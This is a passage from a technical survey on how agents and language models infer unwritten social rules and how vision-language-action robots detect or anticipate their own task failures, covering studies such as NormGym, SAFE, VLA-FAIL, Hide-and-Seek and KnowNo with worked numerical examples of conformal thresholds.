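How people react to a violation can be evidence of a rule. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, combines evidence from people's plans with evidence from sanctions. In the paper's simulations, there is a 99% chance that someone notices a violation, a 99% chance that they then punish it, and a 1% chance of punishment for some unrelated reason. With these values, a shout at the person who crossed the patch would raise the hospital robot's estimate of the probability that crossing is forbidden from 0.58 to 0.99, and silence would lower it to about 0.03. Real bystanders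 are much less reliable, so their silence should be treated as weaker evidence that crossing is allowed.

The person may also have had a good reason to cross, such as an emergency, in which case the violation is poor evidence against the rule. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes an algorithm for extracting the reasons a norm does not apply in a particular context.

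Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with plan recognition and with a data-mining method that learns from sanctions. The newcomer watched 20 journeys through a random network of 35 points and then chose its own routes. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the newcomer's chosen routes that obeyed the rules, and the second is the share of permitted routes that it accepted as permitted.

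| Probability of violation | Bayesian | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Plan recognition failed even when nearly everyone complied, which is the condition it was meant for. It inferred about 27 rules, which together ruled out every permitted route. The threshold of 0.5 may explain some of this, because it kept a rule even when the evidence against it was nearly twice as strong as the evidence for it. The simulation also used the types of rule that the Bayesian method was built to represent. But Oren and Meneguzzi, whose method plan recognition was, co-wrote the comparison, so it is unlikely to have been set up to make plan recognition look bad.

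The Bayesian newcomer still broke a rule on a third or more of its routes, and it needed a list of every possible rule at the start. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate rules and a random search through them. Cranefield and Dhiman tested this method on a simulated robot arm.

### Five rules in a simulated orchard

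In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested Bayesian learning in a richer setting. Their agents collected apples, which grew back more slowly if the agents stripped an area or let the river get dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules about matters such as taking apples from someone else's territory, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules.

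For each possible rule, the newcomer calculated how likely the others' actions would be if the others were pursuing their own interests under that rule alone. It used the result to update the rule's probability, and adopted the rule once the probability reached 0.95. It assumed that the others knew the rules and mostly followed them.

By the end, it had learned 83% of the true rules, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were true. It had adopted roughly four true rules and nine false ones. A quarter of the way through, the figures were 25% and 47%, so watching longer helped it find the true rules but also led it to adopt more false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one rule, just 6% of the rules it adopted were true.

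The newcomer inferred some of the false rules because it never saw anyone break them. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely became very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. Other false rules overlapped with true ones, because the newcomer judged each rule separately. For example, if cleaners must act when pollution passes 30%, their behaviour also fits a rule that they must act at 40%.

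The newcomer also missed a real obligation, that farmers must pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the obligation did not exist. After 300 steps, it gave the rule an average probability of only 0.4.

This is much faster than methods that learn by trial and error, which Oldenburg and Tan say need millions of steps. The speed comes partly from assuming that everyone shares a set of rules, but this assumption can create rules where there were none. When three newcomers with no rules watched one another, they tried out possible rules, took each other's attempts as evidence, and came to agree on several rules, many of which served no purpose.

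### Language models that look for violations

If the rules are already written down, the system only has to notice when people break them. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on ten household rules and 80 short stories about a family. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events, such as a child entering a room or a phone ringing, and the model had to decide whether each rule had been broken. The majority view of three people counted as the correct answer.

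ChatGPT-4 was right 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%. But ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 4% of the cases with no violation. Its figures imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have been right about 79% of the time, almost as often as Mixtral.

About three quarters of ChatGPT-4's alarms were real, but that share would be much lower in a household where violations were rare.

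The models did better on prohibitions than on obligations, with average accuracies of 82% and 68%. He and colleagues suggest that this is because prohibitions are more common in the models' training text. Another possible reason is that breaking a prohibition usually adds an event to the story, such as someone entering an occupied bathroom, whereas breaking an obligation may leave one out, such as someone answering the phone.

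The wording of the instructions mattered too. He and colleagues had to tell the models that nobody else was in the house and that anything the story did not mention had not happened. A robot's record of events is rarely that complete. ChatGPT-4 often answered that it could not tell, and He and colleagues counted this as "no violation" because the human judges never answered that way. A real system that could not tell could ask someone.

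These models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. The test also gave the older models the rules in advance, whereas two studies from 2026 examined whether language models can discover rules themselves.

### Language models that have to discover the rule

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had a small language model join two others discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 rules were arbitrary, so the newcomer could not rely on conventions from its training.

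A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Adding a separate module that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group helped a good deal, though the results varied between rules and models.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best tended to copy the most habits. Copying everything can be sensible if it has no downside and breaking a rule means exclusion. To test this, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the members habits that used up words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but most of the newcomers kept copying. With the strongest module, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

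*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café with other agents. The newcomer has to complete two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden rule may forbid one of the doors, allow movement only on even-numbered turns, set the shape of the queue or reserve seats for certain groups. All 50 rules are arbitrary, and the newcomer can physically break any of them.

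Whenever an agent breaks the rule, a red X that everyone can see appears on it for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each of its own violations, as much as it earns for completing both goals. For 200 steps, it chooses actions and keeps a written guess about the rule, with its confidence in that guess. It can look back at the last ten steps and up to five earlier violations.

Li and colleagues then hold the guess fixed and test the newcomer in new situations, both in the same café and in a place it has not seen. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so the newcomer cannot obey by luck just by taking it. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both goals without ever breaking the rule.

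| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the goals in the café, so the goals were not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was told the rule, so its main problem was finding the rule rather than following it. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each rule. The human figure therefore shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

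The stronger models improved their guesses quickly in the first 50 steps and then made little progress, although they kept breaking the rule. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in another group, then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without punishment. Every real violation brings a red X, so any one of those moves could disprove the guess, but the model changed it only after it was punished itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

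A robot that learns this way would have to offend people before it learned their rules. It might also raise many false alarms if it used its guesses to judge others, because 43% of the individual rules in Opus 5's final guesses were unsupported additions, such as areas that agents supposedly had to avoid.

GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Wynn and colleagues' newcomers at ignoring habits. Li and colleagues took eight rules the model had mastered and gave all the other agents an unenforced habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight rules, and never mistook the habit for the main rule. This was an easier test, because it left out every rule the model had found difficult.

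Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves. Training raised its success on new rules of the same type only from 0% to 13.7%, and the model still hardly changed its guesses about the rules after watching other agents.

NormGym is also simpler than most workplaces, because its rules never change and everyone can see each punishment immediately.

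### Rules that apply only to some people

A rule may apply to only one group, and a robot that combines groups can miss it. Suppose the hospital robot watches ten porters, who all go round the marked patch, and ten nurses, four of whom walk across it. If the robot treats them as one group, the probability of a rule falls to 0.04, but if it considers the porters separately, the probability is 0.92.

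Observers have less evidence about a rule when it applies to only part of a group. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, some obligations applied only to cleaners or farmers, so a newcomer could learn them from only one or two agents. As new agents gradually replaced old ones, these obligations often disappeared, even when each agent lived for 600 steps. A ban on taking too many apples, which applied to everyone, survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps.

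Online communities of AI agents seem to develop local norms too. *MoltNet* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and used a language model to look for norms in groups of similar posts. It found at least one clear norm in 130 of 189 communities. It also found that agents objected to violations, which is better evidence of rules than similar posts, since those could also come from a shared habit.

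### When rules change or most people break them

A system that has long been confident about a rule can be slow to detect that the rule has ended. Suppose the hospital robot has watched 100 people go round the patch, and the hospital then drops the rule. If 40% of people now walk across, the robot must watch about 80 more people, on average, before it rates the rule as likely to be gone as to be in force. Giving less weight to old observations would speed this up but also make the robot forget rules it rarely sees in use.

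Another solution is to look for the change directly. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) uses a running total called CUSUM to do this for harmful norms among software agents. Suppose 5% of people normally break a rule each day, and the system allows another five percentage points for chance. Each day it adds the number of percentage points by which the violation rate exceeds 10%, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 50. If violations jump to 40%, the total grows by 30 a day and the alarm comes on the second day. If they rise only to 15%, the total grows by 5 a day and the alarm comes on the eleventh.

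The alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the rule has. For an unwritten convention, such as which side of a corridor people use, a change in behaviour is nearly the same as a change in the rule. If most people ignore the convention and nobody objects, the system should stop treating departures from it as violations. Otherwise it will keep raising false alarms.

A written safety rule is different, because it remains binding and the danger remains the same however often people break it. The drivers who passed the school bus in Austin did not make it legal or safe for a robotaxi to follow them. A lack of punishment is also weak evidence that something is allowed, since most people who speed are never caught. A robot should therefore keep its forecast of what people will do separate from its record of what is allowed. It can expect drivers to pass the bus, and take care around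 them, without treating their behaviour as permission to pass.

A machine that copies common violations would also make them more common, especially if other machines learn from it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge among AI agents can become entrenched and exclude agents that do not conform.

If most people break a written rule, an alarm for every violation would be correct but not very useful. A single report to whoever is responsible for the rule would be better, because that person can enforce it, change it or find out why people ignore it. Meanwhile, the robot should keep following the rule, unless doing so would put someone in danger.

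## Robot arms that learn normal from their own successful runs

When a robot arm works alone, its behaviour is normal if it leads to success at the task, such as putting a mug in a microwave, and there are no group rules to infer. Engineers can record successful runs and build a detector that flags behaviour that differs from them. But the recorded runs show only some of the ways to succeed, so the detector must distinguish harmless new behaviour from the start of a failure, early enough for someone to step in.

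### A feeding robot that reconstructed its sensor signals

Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2018) built an anomaly detector for a robot that feeds people, described in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The researchers trained theirs on feedings in which nothing went wrong, so it reconstructed normal combinations of the robot's 17 sensor signals well and abnormal ones badly. The detector raised an alarm when the signals differed from their reconstruction by more than a threshold, which varied with the state of the task.

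They evaluated it on 1,555 feedings, with 12 types of anomaly. Its AUROC was 0.871, higher than that of five other detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal run gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. It covers every possible threshold and does not show how many false alarms a person being fed would get.

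The right response to an alarm also depends on the task. A feeding robot, for example, may need to withdraw the spoon gently, because freezing with it in someone's mouth is not safe.

### SAFE and the inside of the robot's network

The feeding detector only had to work on one task. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, may have to close a drawer and then unfold an unfamiliar cloth. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30% to 60% at new ones. A detector that treated everything new as a failure would therefore raise many false alarms. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, learns its score from both successful and failed runs, but uses only successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

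SAFE reads the features in the model's last layer, the numbers the network computes just before turning them into movements. When the researchers plotted these features for the model π0-FAST, those from failing runs clustered in the same region whatever the task. In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

A small second network turns the features into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, judges each moment separately and adds up the results:

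s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Here eₜ is the features at step t, g is the small network, and σ maps the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory of earlier steps and gives a single score between 0 and 1. Training needs only one label per run, success or failure, and pushes the score up throughout every failed run and down throughout every successful one. Training usually takes less than a minute, and the finished detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

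The researchers tested SAFE in two simulators, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and on a real Franka arm. On the real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. In every test they kept some tasks out of the detector's training. The table gives the AUROC for tasks the detector had trained on and for those it had not.

| Robot model and test | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen |
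|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 |

The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore have looked perfect. To prevent this, the researchers cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest.

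The results were least encouraging on the real arm. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP scored 0.642, while a simple measure of distance to stored features scored 0.603. Both scores varied by about 0.05 depending on which tasks were chosen, so the difference may be due to chance. A plot of the real arm's features also showed no clear failure region. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

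"Unseen" also means different things in these tests. The models in LIBERO had already trained on that simulator's tasks, so the held-out tasks were new only to the detector. The researchers did not train the model further on the real arm, which may partly explain why detection was harder there.

### A threshold that changes during the run

Even a successful run has awkward moments. The failure score may rise while the gripper closes on a mug and fall again once the mug is secure, so a threshold that suits the grasp is too high for the rest of the run. SAFE therefore uses a form of conformal calibration that gives each moment its own threshold. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, set out the recipe step by step. (This is a different Park from the one who worked on the feeding robot.)

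The recipe divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group shows how the score normally changes during a run, and the second shows how much extra room to allow. Suppose the first group has three runs, scored at three moments:

| | Start | Grasp | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Run 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
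| Spread | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The spread is the distance between the average and the run farthest from it at that moment. With more runs, the method would exclude the most extreme ones before measuring the spread.

The second group has nine runs. For each of them, the recipe finds the moment when the score was furthest above the average, measured in spreads. A run with scores of 0.11, 0.55 and 0.22 is 0.5, 1.5 and 0.4 spreads above, so its result is 1.5. Let the nine results be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1. If the operator accepts false alarms on 20% of successful runs, the recipe takes the eighth smallest, 2.0, and calls it h. The threshold at each moment is then

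threshold = average + h × spread,

which gives 0.14 at the start, 0.60 during the grasp and 0.30 during placing. A new run that scores 0.12, 0.55 and 0.35 raises an alarm during placing, although 0.35 would have been unremarkable during the grasp.

The 20% limit covers the whole run because each calibration run contributes only its worst moment. A 20% limit on each check would be far weaker, since a run may include hundreds of checks.

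Park and colleagues compared this moving threshold with constant ones using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. With π0 on unseen LIBERO tasks, their detector reached 89.2% with the moving threshold and about 70% with either of two constant thresholds. With OpenVLA, it reached 83.4% with the moving threshold and 83.3% with a calibrated constant one.

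The moving threshold assumes that all runs proceed at roughly the same pace. If a robot takes twice as long to reach the mug, the detector compares its grasp with the placing stage of earlier runs and may raise a false alarm.

### Plans that keep changing

Several detectors from 2026 look for other signs of trouble, such as a robot that keeps changing its plan. A vision-language-action model often plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and plans again from a new camera image. The new plan should roughly agree with the unused part of the old one.

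*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures this agreement by dividing the average difference between the old and new plans by the distance the arm moves in the new one. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm over the next three moments, and the new one puts it at 30, 28 and 26 cm. The average difference is 4 cm and the new plan covers 4 cm, so the score is 1. In a 40 cm sweep, where precision matters less, the same difference would score only 0.1.

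Robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, so the detector averages the score over time and gives the newest value a weight of 10%. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the averaged score reaches 0.41 after five plans and 0.65 after ten. This filters out single changes of plan but delays the alarm.

VLA-FAIL therefore also measures how far the model's current internal features are from those in its training demonstrations. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is also used for drones, and raises an alarm if either this distance or the disagreement exceeds its threshold. It needs no failed runs for training, which is useful because collecting them can cause damage.

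Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two robot models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs for each pairing of model and task. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, ranged from 0.63 on a task with cups to 1.00 on a long kitchen task. Combining plan disagreement with feature distance did not always help. When the other model did the kitchen task, plan disagreement alone scored 0.99, feature distance alone scored 0.62, and the two together scored 0.74. Someone who knew in advance how the robot would fail would have left out feature distance, but people usually don't know that in advance.

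They measured earliness as the average time of the alarm, expressed as a share of the run. They counted a missed failure as an alarm at the very end, and averaged over levels of precision. The result ranged from 0.08 on a stacking task to 0.49 on the cups. An alarm at 0.08 leaves 92% of the run to intervene.

A robot can also fail while its plans stay steady. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found in *FailureSpot* that π0 often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, OpenVLA tends to freeze, and π0-FAST tends to swing its arm about. They trained a detector, without human labels, to predict a score based on plan disagreement and the size of the movements. Its AUROC for whole runs, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was 0.76 with π0-FAST but 0.36 with each of the other two. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate failed runs as less suspicious than successful ones.

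Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in VLA-FAIL, which can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They suggest adding a monitor that uses language to judge whether the robot is doing what it was told.

### Small random changes to the network

Another approach is to change the robot's network slightly and see whether its plan changes. If training has firmly taught the network what to do in a situation, small changes should hardly affect the plan. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of the network and add small random numbers to some of each copy's weights. The original and the copies all plan from the same image, and the uncertainty score is the variance of their planned movements. Only the original controls the robot.

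Many models start each plan from random noise. Lee and Har keep this noise fixed while altering the network's weights, so any difference between the plans comes from the weights. A simpler method is to leave the network unchanged and generate several plans from different noise, but those plans may differ only because there are several good ways to pick up a cup.

The researchers tested both methods on 6,000 simulated runs in which they moved objects or changed the objects' appearance or the surroundings. Altering the weights gave an average AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 0.814 and 71.2% for repeated planning. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.961 across the 12 sets of tasks. On average, the alarm came 56% of the way through the run with altered weights and 49% with repeated planning. These times cover only the failures each method detected, and leave out sets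 of tasks where a method performed badly.

The method needs no training, but the strength of the random changes must be tuned. Lee and Har set it to 0.6 in simulation. On a real arm that put a cup in a box, the best strength was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40. They chose the value using 20 successful and 10 failed runs, so this test still required some failures. With that value, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.862 on 50 runs with a cup of a different colour, and its alarms came about halfway through the failed runs.

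### Learning when a failure begins

SAFE's training is flawed because it applies one label to the whole run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the run is labelled "failed", and SAFE learns to treat the good grasp as part of the failure.

Park and colleagues also use the single label, but their detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones, wherever the peaks occur. It then treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the probable start of the failure, and learns to give higher scores after that point than before it.

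This is the detector that Park and colleagues used to compare thresholds in LIBERO. In another simulator, VLABench, its balanced accuracy with a model called π0.5 was 85.6% on seen tasks and 71.3% on unseen ones. On a real arm, its balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 91.4% for tasks with cubes and 97.2% for kitchen tasks. However, Park and colleagues had trained the robot, though not the detector, on all of those real tasks, and each test of an unseen task had only 40 runs.

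They also compared the alarms with the moment each failure began, which the AI model GPT-5.2 judged from video. Human raters agreed with 90.7% of a sample of its judgements. On average, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the failure began, by 2% to 8% of the length of the run. SAFE-MLP's alarms came 27% of a run after the failure began on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, probably because its score adds up over time and so rises slowly. These averages cover only detected failures.

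Ma and colleagues instead had people mark when the robot went off course, but only in a few runs. They first trained the detector to imitate the rough score from plans and movements, then asked for labels on the runs it was least sure about, which made up 15% of all runs on the seen tasks. For single moments on unseen tasks, the best AUROC was 0.905 with π0, 0.858 with π0-FAST and 0.665 with OpenVLA. For whole runs on unseen tasks with OpenVLA, one version of FailureSpot scored 0.503, about the same as guessing.

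Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a detector trained on the aftermath of failures learns what a dropped bowl looks like, when it should learn what happens before the drop. They therefore discard everything after the failure starts. They count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes no later than the failure itself. Their score is the share of failures detected, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

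| Test | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of skill and objects | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

On the real robot's unseen tasks, the new detector was only a little better than random flagging. SAFE-LSTM did about as well there, at 25.1%, and did better than the new detector with GR00T, at 51.2%. The new detector led most clearly on new skills, where SAFE-LSTM scored 30.1%. Predicting failure early in an unfamiliar task is evidently much harder than recognising a failure once it has happened.

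The figures for different detectors cannot be ranked together, because even the same detector gets different results from different teams. With OpenVLA on unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.735 in its own paper and 0.545 in the tests by Ma and colleagues, who trained it on three tasks instead of seven.

### What an early alarm is worth

In most of these tests, the researchers let each run finish and worked out afterwards when an alarm would have sounded. An early alarm therefore shows that there was time to intervene, but not that intervening would have worked.

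An alarm can come too early to be informative. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP detected 40% of the failures after the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong. The detector may have been responding to a difficult starting position. That could be a good reason to ask a person for help before starting, but the person would have no mistake to correct.

There is some evidence that the scores can improve a robot's behaviour. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several plans at each step and carry out the one with the lowest failure score. Its success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. Podolinsky and colleagues paused a robot when the alarm sounded and nudged its gripper towards the right place. In simulation, the nudge put a bowl in the correct compartment of a drainer, and on a real arm it helped the gripper grasp a toy or real mushroom it would otherwise have missed. The researchers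 demonstrated these nudges in single cases and did not measure how often they help.

Acting on alarms also makes them harder to evaluate. Once someone stops a robot, nobody can tell whether that run would have succeeded. To measure the false-alarm rate, an operator has to let some flagged runs continue, which is reasonable when the robot is handling a soft toy and a bowl but not when it is putting a spoon in someone's mouth.

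### Testing the guarantee

As with any conformal threshold, the guarantee covers only false alarms, and only on runs that resemble the calibration runs.

*SAFE* set thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. Lee and Har likewise state that their guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions. They use a constant threshold because a changed scene can also change the robot's pace.

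The false-alarm targets are loose. Park and colleagues averaged their main results over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 25%, a robot could interrupt up to 25 of every 100 successful runs and still meet the target. Stricter targets need more data. On the real arm, they had at most 12 calibration runs for the seen tasks and used about 70% of these, or roughly eight, to set the width of the band. Eight runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in nine, or about 11%.

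Podolinsky and colleagues tested a standard conformal threshold in 14 experiments. It met its target in 57% to 71% of them on seen tasks, depending on the target, and in at most 21% on unseen tasks. The result on seen tasks is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and an individual set can easily produce a threshold that is somewhat too low. But an operator has only one calibration set, and may reasonably expect the guarantee to hold for it.

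They therefore use a stricter procedure called Learn-then-Test, which requires failed runs as well as successful ones. It searches for thresholds that meet both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected in time, with 90% confidence that both targets hold. If it finds none, it gives no threshold. On seen tasks, both targets held in every experiment where it gave one. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the experiments where it gave a threshold, and the detection target held in 57% to 90%.

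Learn-then-Test's large apparent advantage over the standard method rests on an uneven comparison. It refused to give a threshold in four to seven of the 14 experiments, presumably those with the weakest detectors, while the standard method had to give one in all 14. The refusals are still useful, because an operator learns before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

Limits on both kinds of error also make it possible to calculate how many alarms will be real. If a share π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β of the failures, and it raises false alarms on at most a share α of the successes, then the precision is at least

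πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With β at 60% and α at 20%, at least 75% of alarms are real if half of all runs fail, as roughly half do for OpenVLA in LIBERO. If a better robot fails in only 5% of runs, that minimum drops to 14%. A detector that seems useful in the laboratory may therefore become a nuisance as the robot improves, even if its error rates stay the same.

### Whether unusual inputs predict failure

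Detectors that learn only from successful runs rely on the assumption that unfamiliar situations lead to failure. The evidence for this is mixed. Lee and Har tested a detector called RND, which measures how unfamiliar the model's internal features are. Its AUROC was 0.968 on one set of altered tasks and 0.542 on another. The AUROC of a simpler measure ranged from 0.362 to 0.948. Successful runs in a changed scene can look as unfamiliar as failed ones.

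On the real arm with the cup, by contrast, RND was the best of the five methods, with an AUROC of 0.948. The robot had one task, and the only planned change was from a green cup to a black one. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity and failure are more closely correlated in such a narrow setting. This would also help explain why the approach suited a feeding robot. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance with OpenVLA fell from 67.0% on seen tasks to 51.3% on unseen ones, which is close to chance.

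Unfamiliarity may be a better guide to how often a robot will fail than to which runs will fail. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use it to predict a robot's success rate when conditions such as the lighting or background change. They take images from the robot's normal surroundings, edit them with a generative model to show each change, and run an anomaly detector on the results. The rate of anomalies lets them predict the success rate without testing the robot under that change. In more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions, the predicted and actual success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average.

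That is accurate enough to identify the worst conditions, but not to distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one. The method also saved effort in training. When the researchers collected new examples under the conditions it predicted would be hardest, performance improved two to seven times.

Even if a detector flags more runs in conditions where the robot fails more often, its alarms may not predict which runs will fail within a condition. Suppose it flags 10% of runs in normal light, where 90% succeed, and 70% of runs in dim light, where 30% succeed. Across the two conditions, the anomaly rate predicts the success rate perfectly. But in dim light, flagged runs might fail just as often as unflagged ones, because the darkness affects them all. An alarm would then be a good reason to switch on a lamp or train the robot in dim light, but not to stop one run and let the next continue.

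## Robots that ask when more than one action seems right

A robot can also check for problems before it moves, by counting how many of its possible next actions are plausible. It acts if only one is plausible and asks a person if several are. This can prevent mistakes that a detector monitoring the arm's movement would miss, because the arm moves in much the same way whether the robot is putting the right or the wrong bowl in a microwave.

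*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. SayCan, an earlier planner, prioritised actions that were relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026), but it did not ask for clarification.

### How KnowNo decides

The language model receives the instruction, a text description of the scene and a few examples from other scenes, and writes four possible next actions. The program adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five options. It then asks the model for the letter of the correct option, and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as that option's score.

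Scoring letters avoids the problem that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length. In a simulation with vague instructions about numbers, the robot asked for help every time when Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, and in 79% of cases when they scored letters.

Language models often give high scores to wrong options, so the scores are not reliable probabilities. KnowNo therefore uses conformal calibration to set a threshold. The researchers collect 400 example tasks, mark the correct option in each and record its score. They choose the threshold so that the correct option would pass in the desired share of tasks. In a new task, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold.

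KnowNo guarantees a limit on how often the right action is missing from the set. Unlike most of the robot-arm detectors, it does not limit false alarms, which here are needless questions. A robot with a poor model can still meet the target by asking about nearly everything.

KnowNo also calibrates a little more strictly than the target requires, which gives 99% confidence that the target holds for the operator's own calibration set. For a plan with several steps, it uses the lowest score that the correct action received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

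### A clear instruction and an ambiguous one

Suppose a robot has nine calibration tasks, in which the correct action scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.45, 0.24 and 0.12. For a target of 80%, the ordinary conformal rule sets the threshold at the eighth highest score, 0.24.

The robot is in front of a microwave, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. One day a user says "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and another day the user just says "put the bowl in the microwave".

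| Option | Score, "the plastic bowl" | Score, "the bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Pick up the plastic bowl and wait | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With the first instruction, only one option reaches 0.24, so the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave. With the second, two options reach it, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If neither were right, the user would stop the robot.

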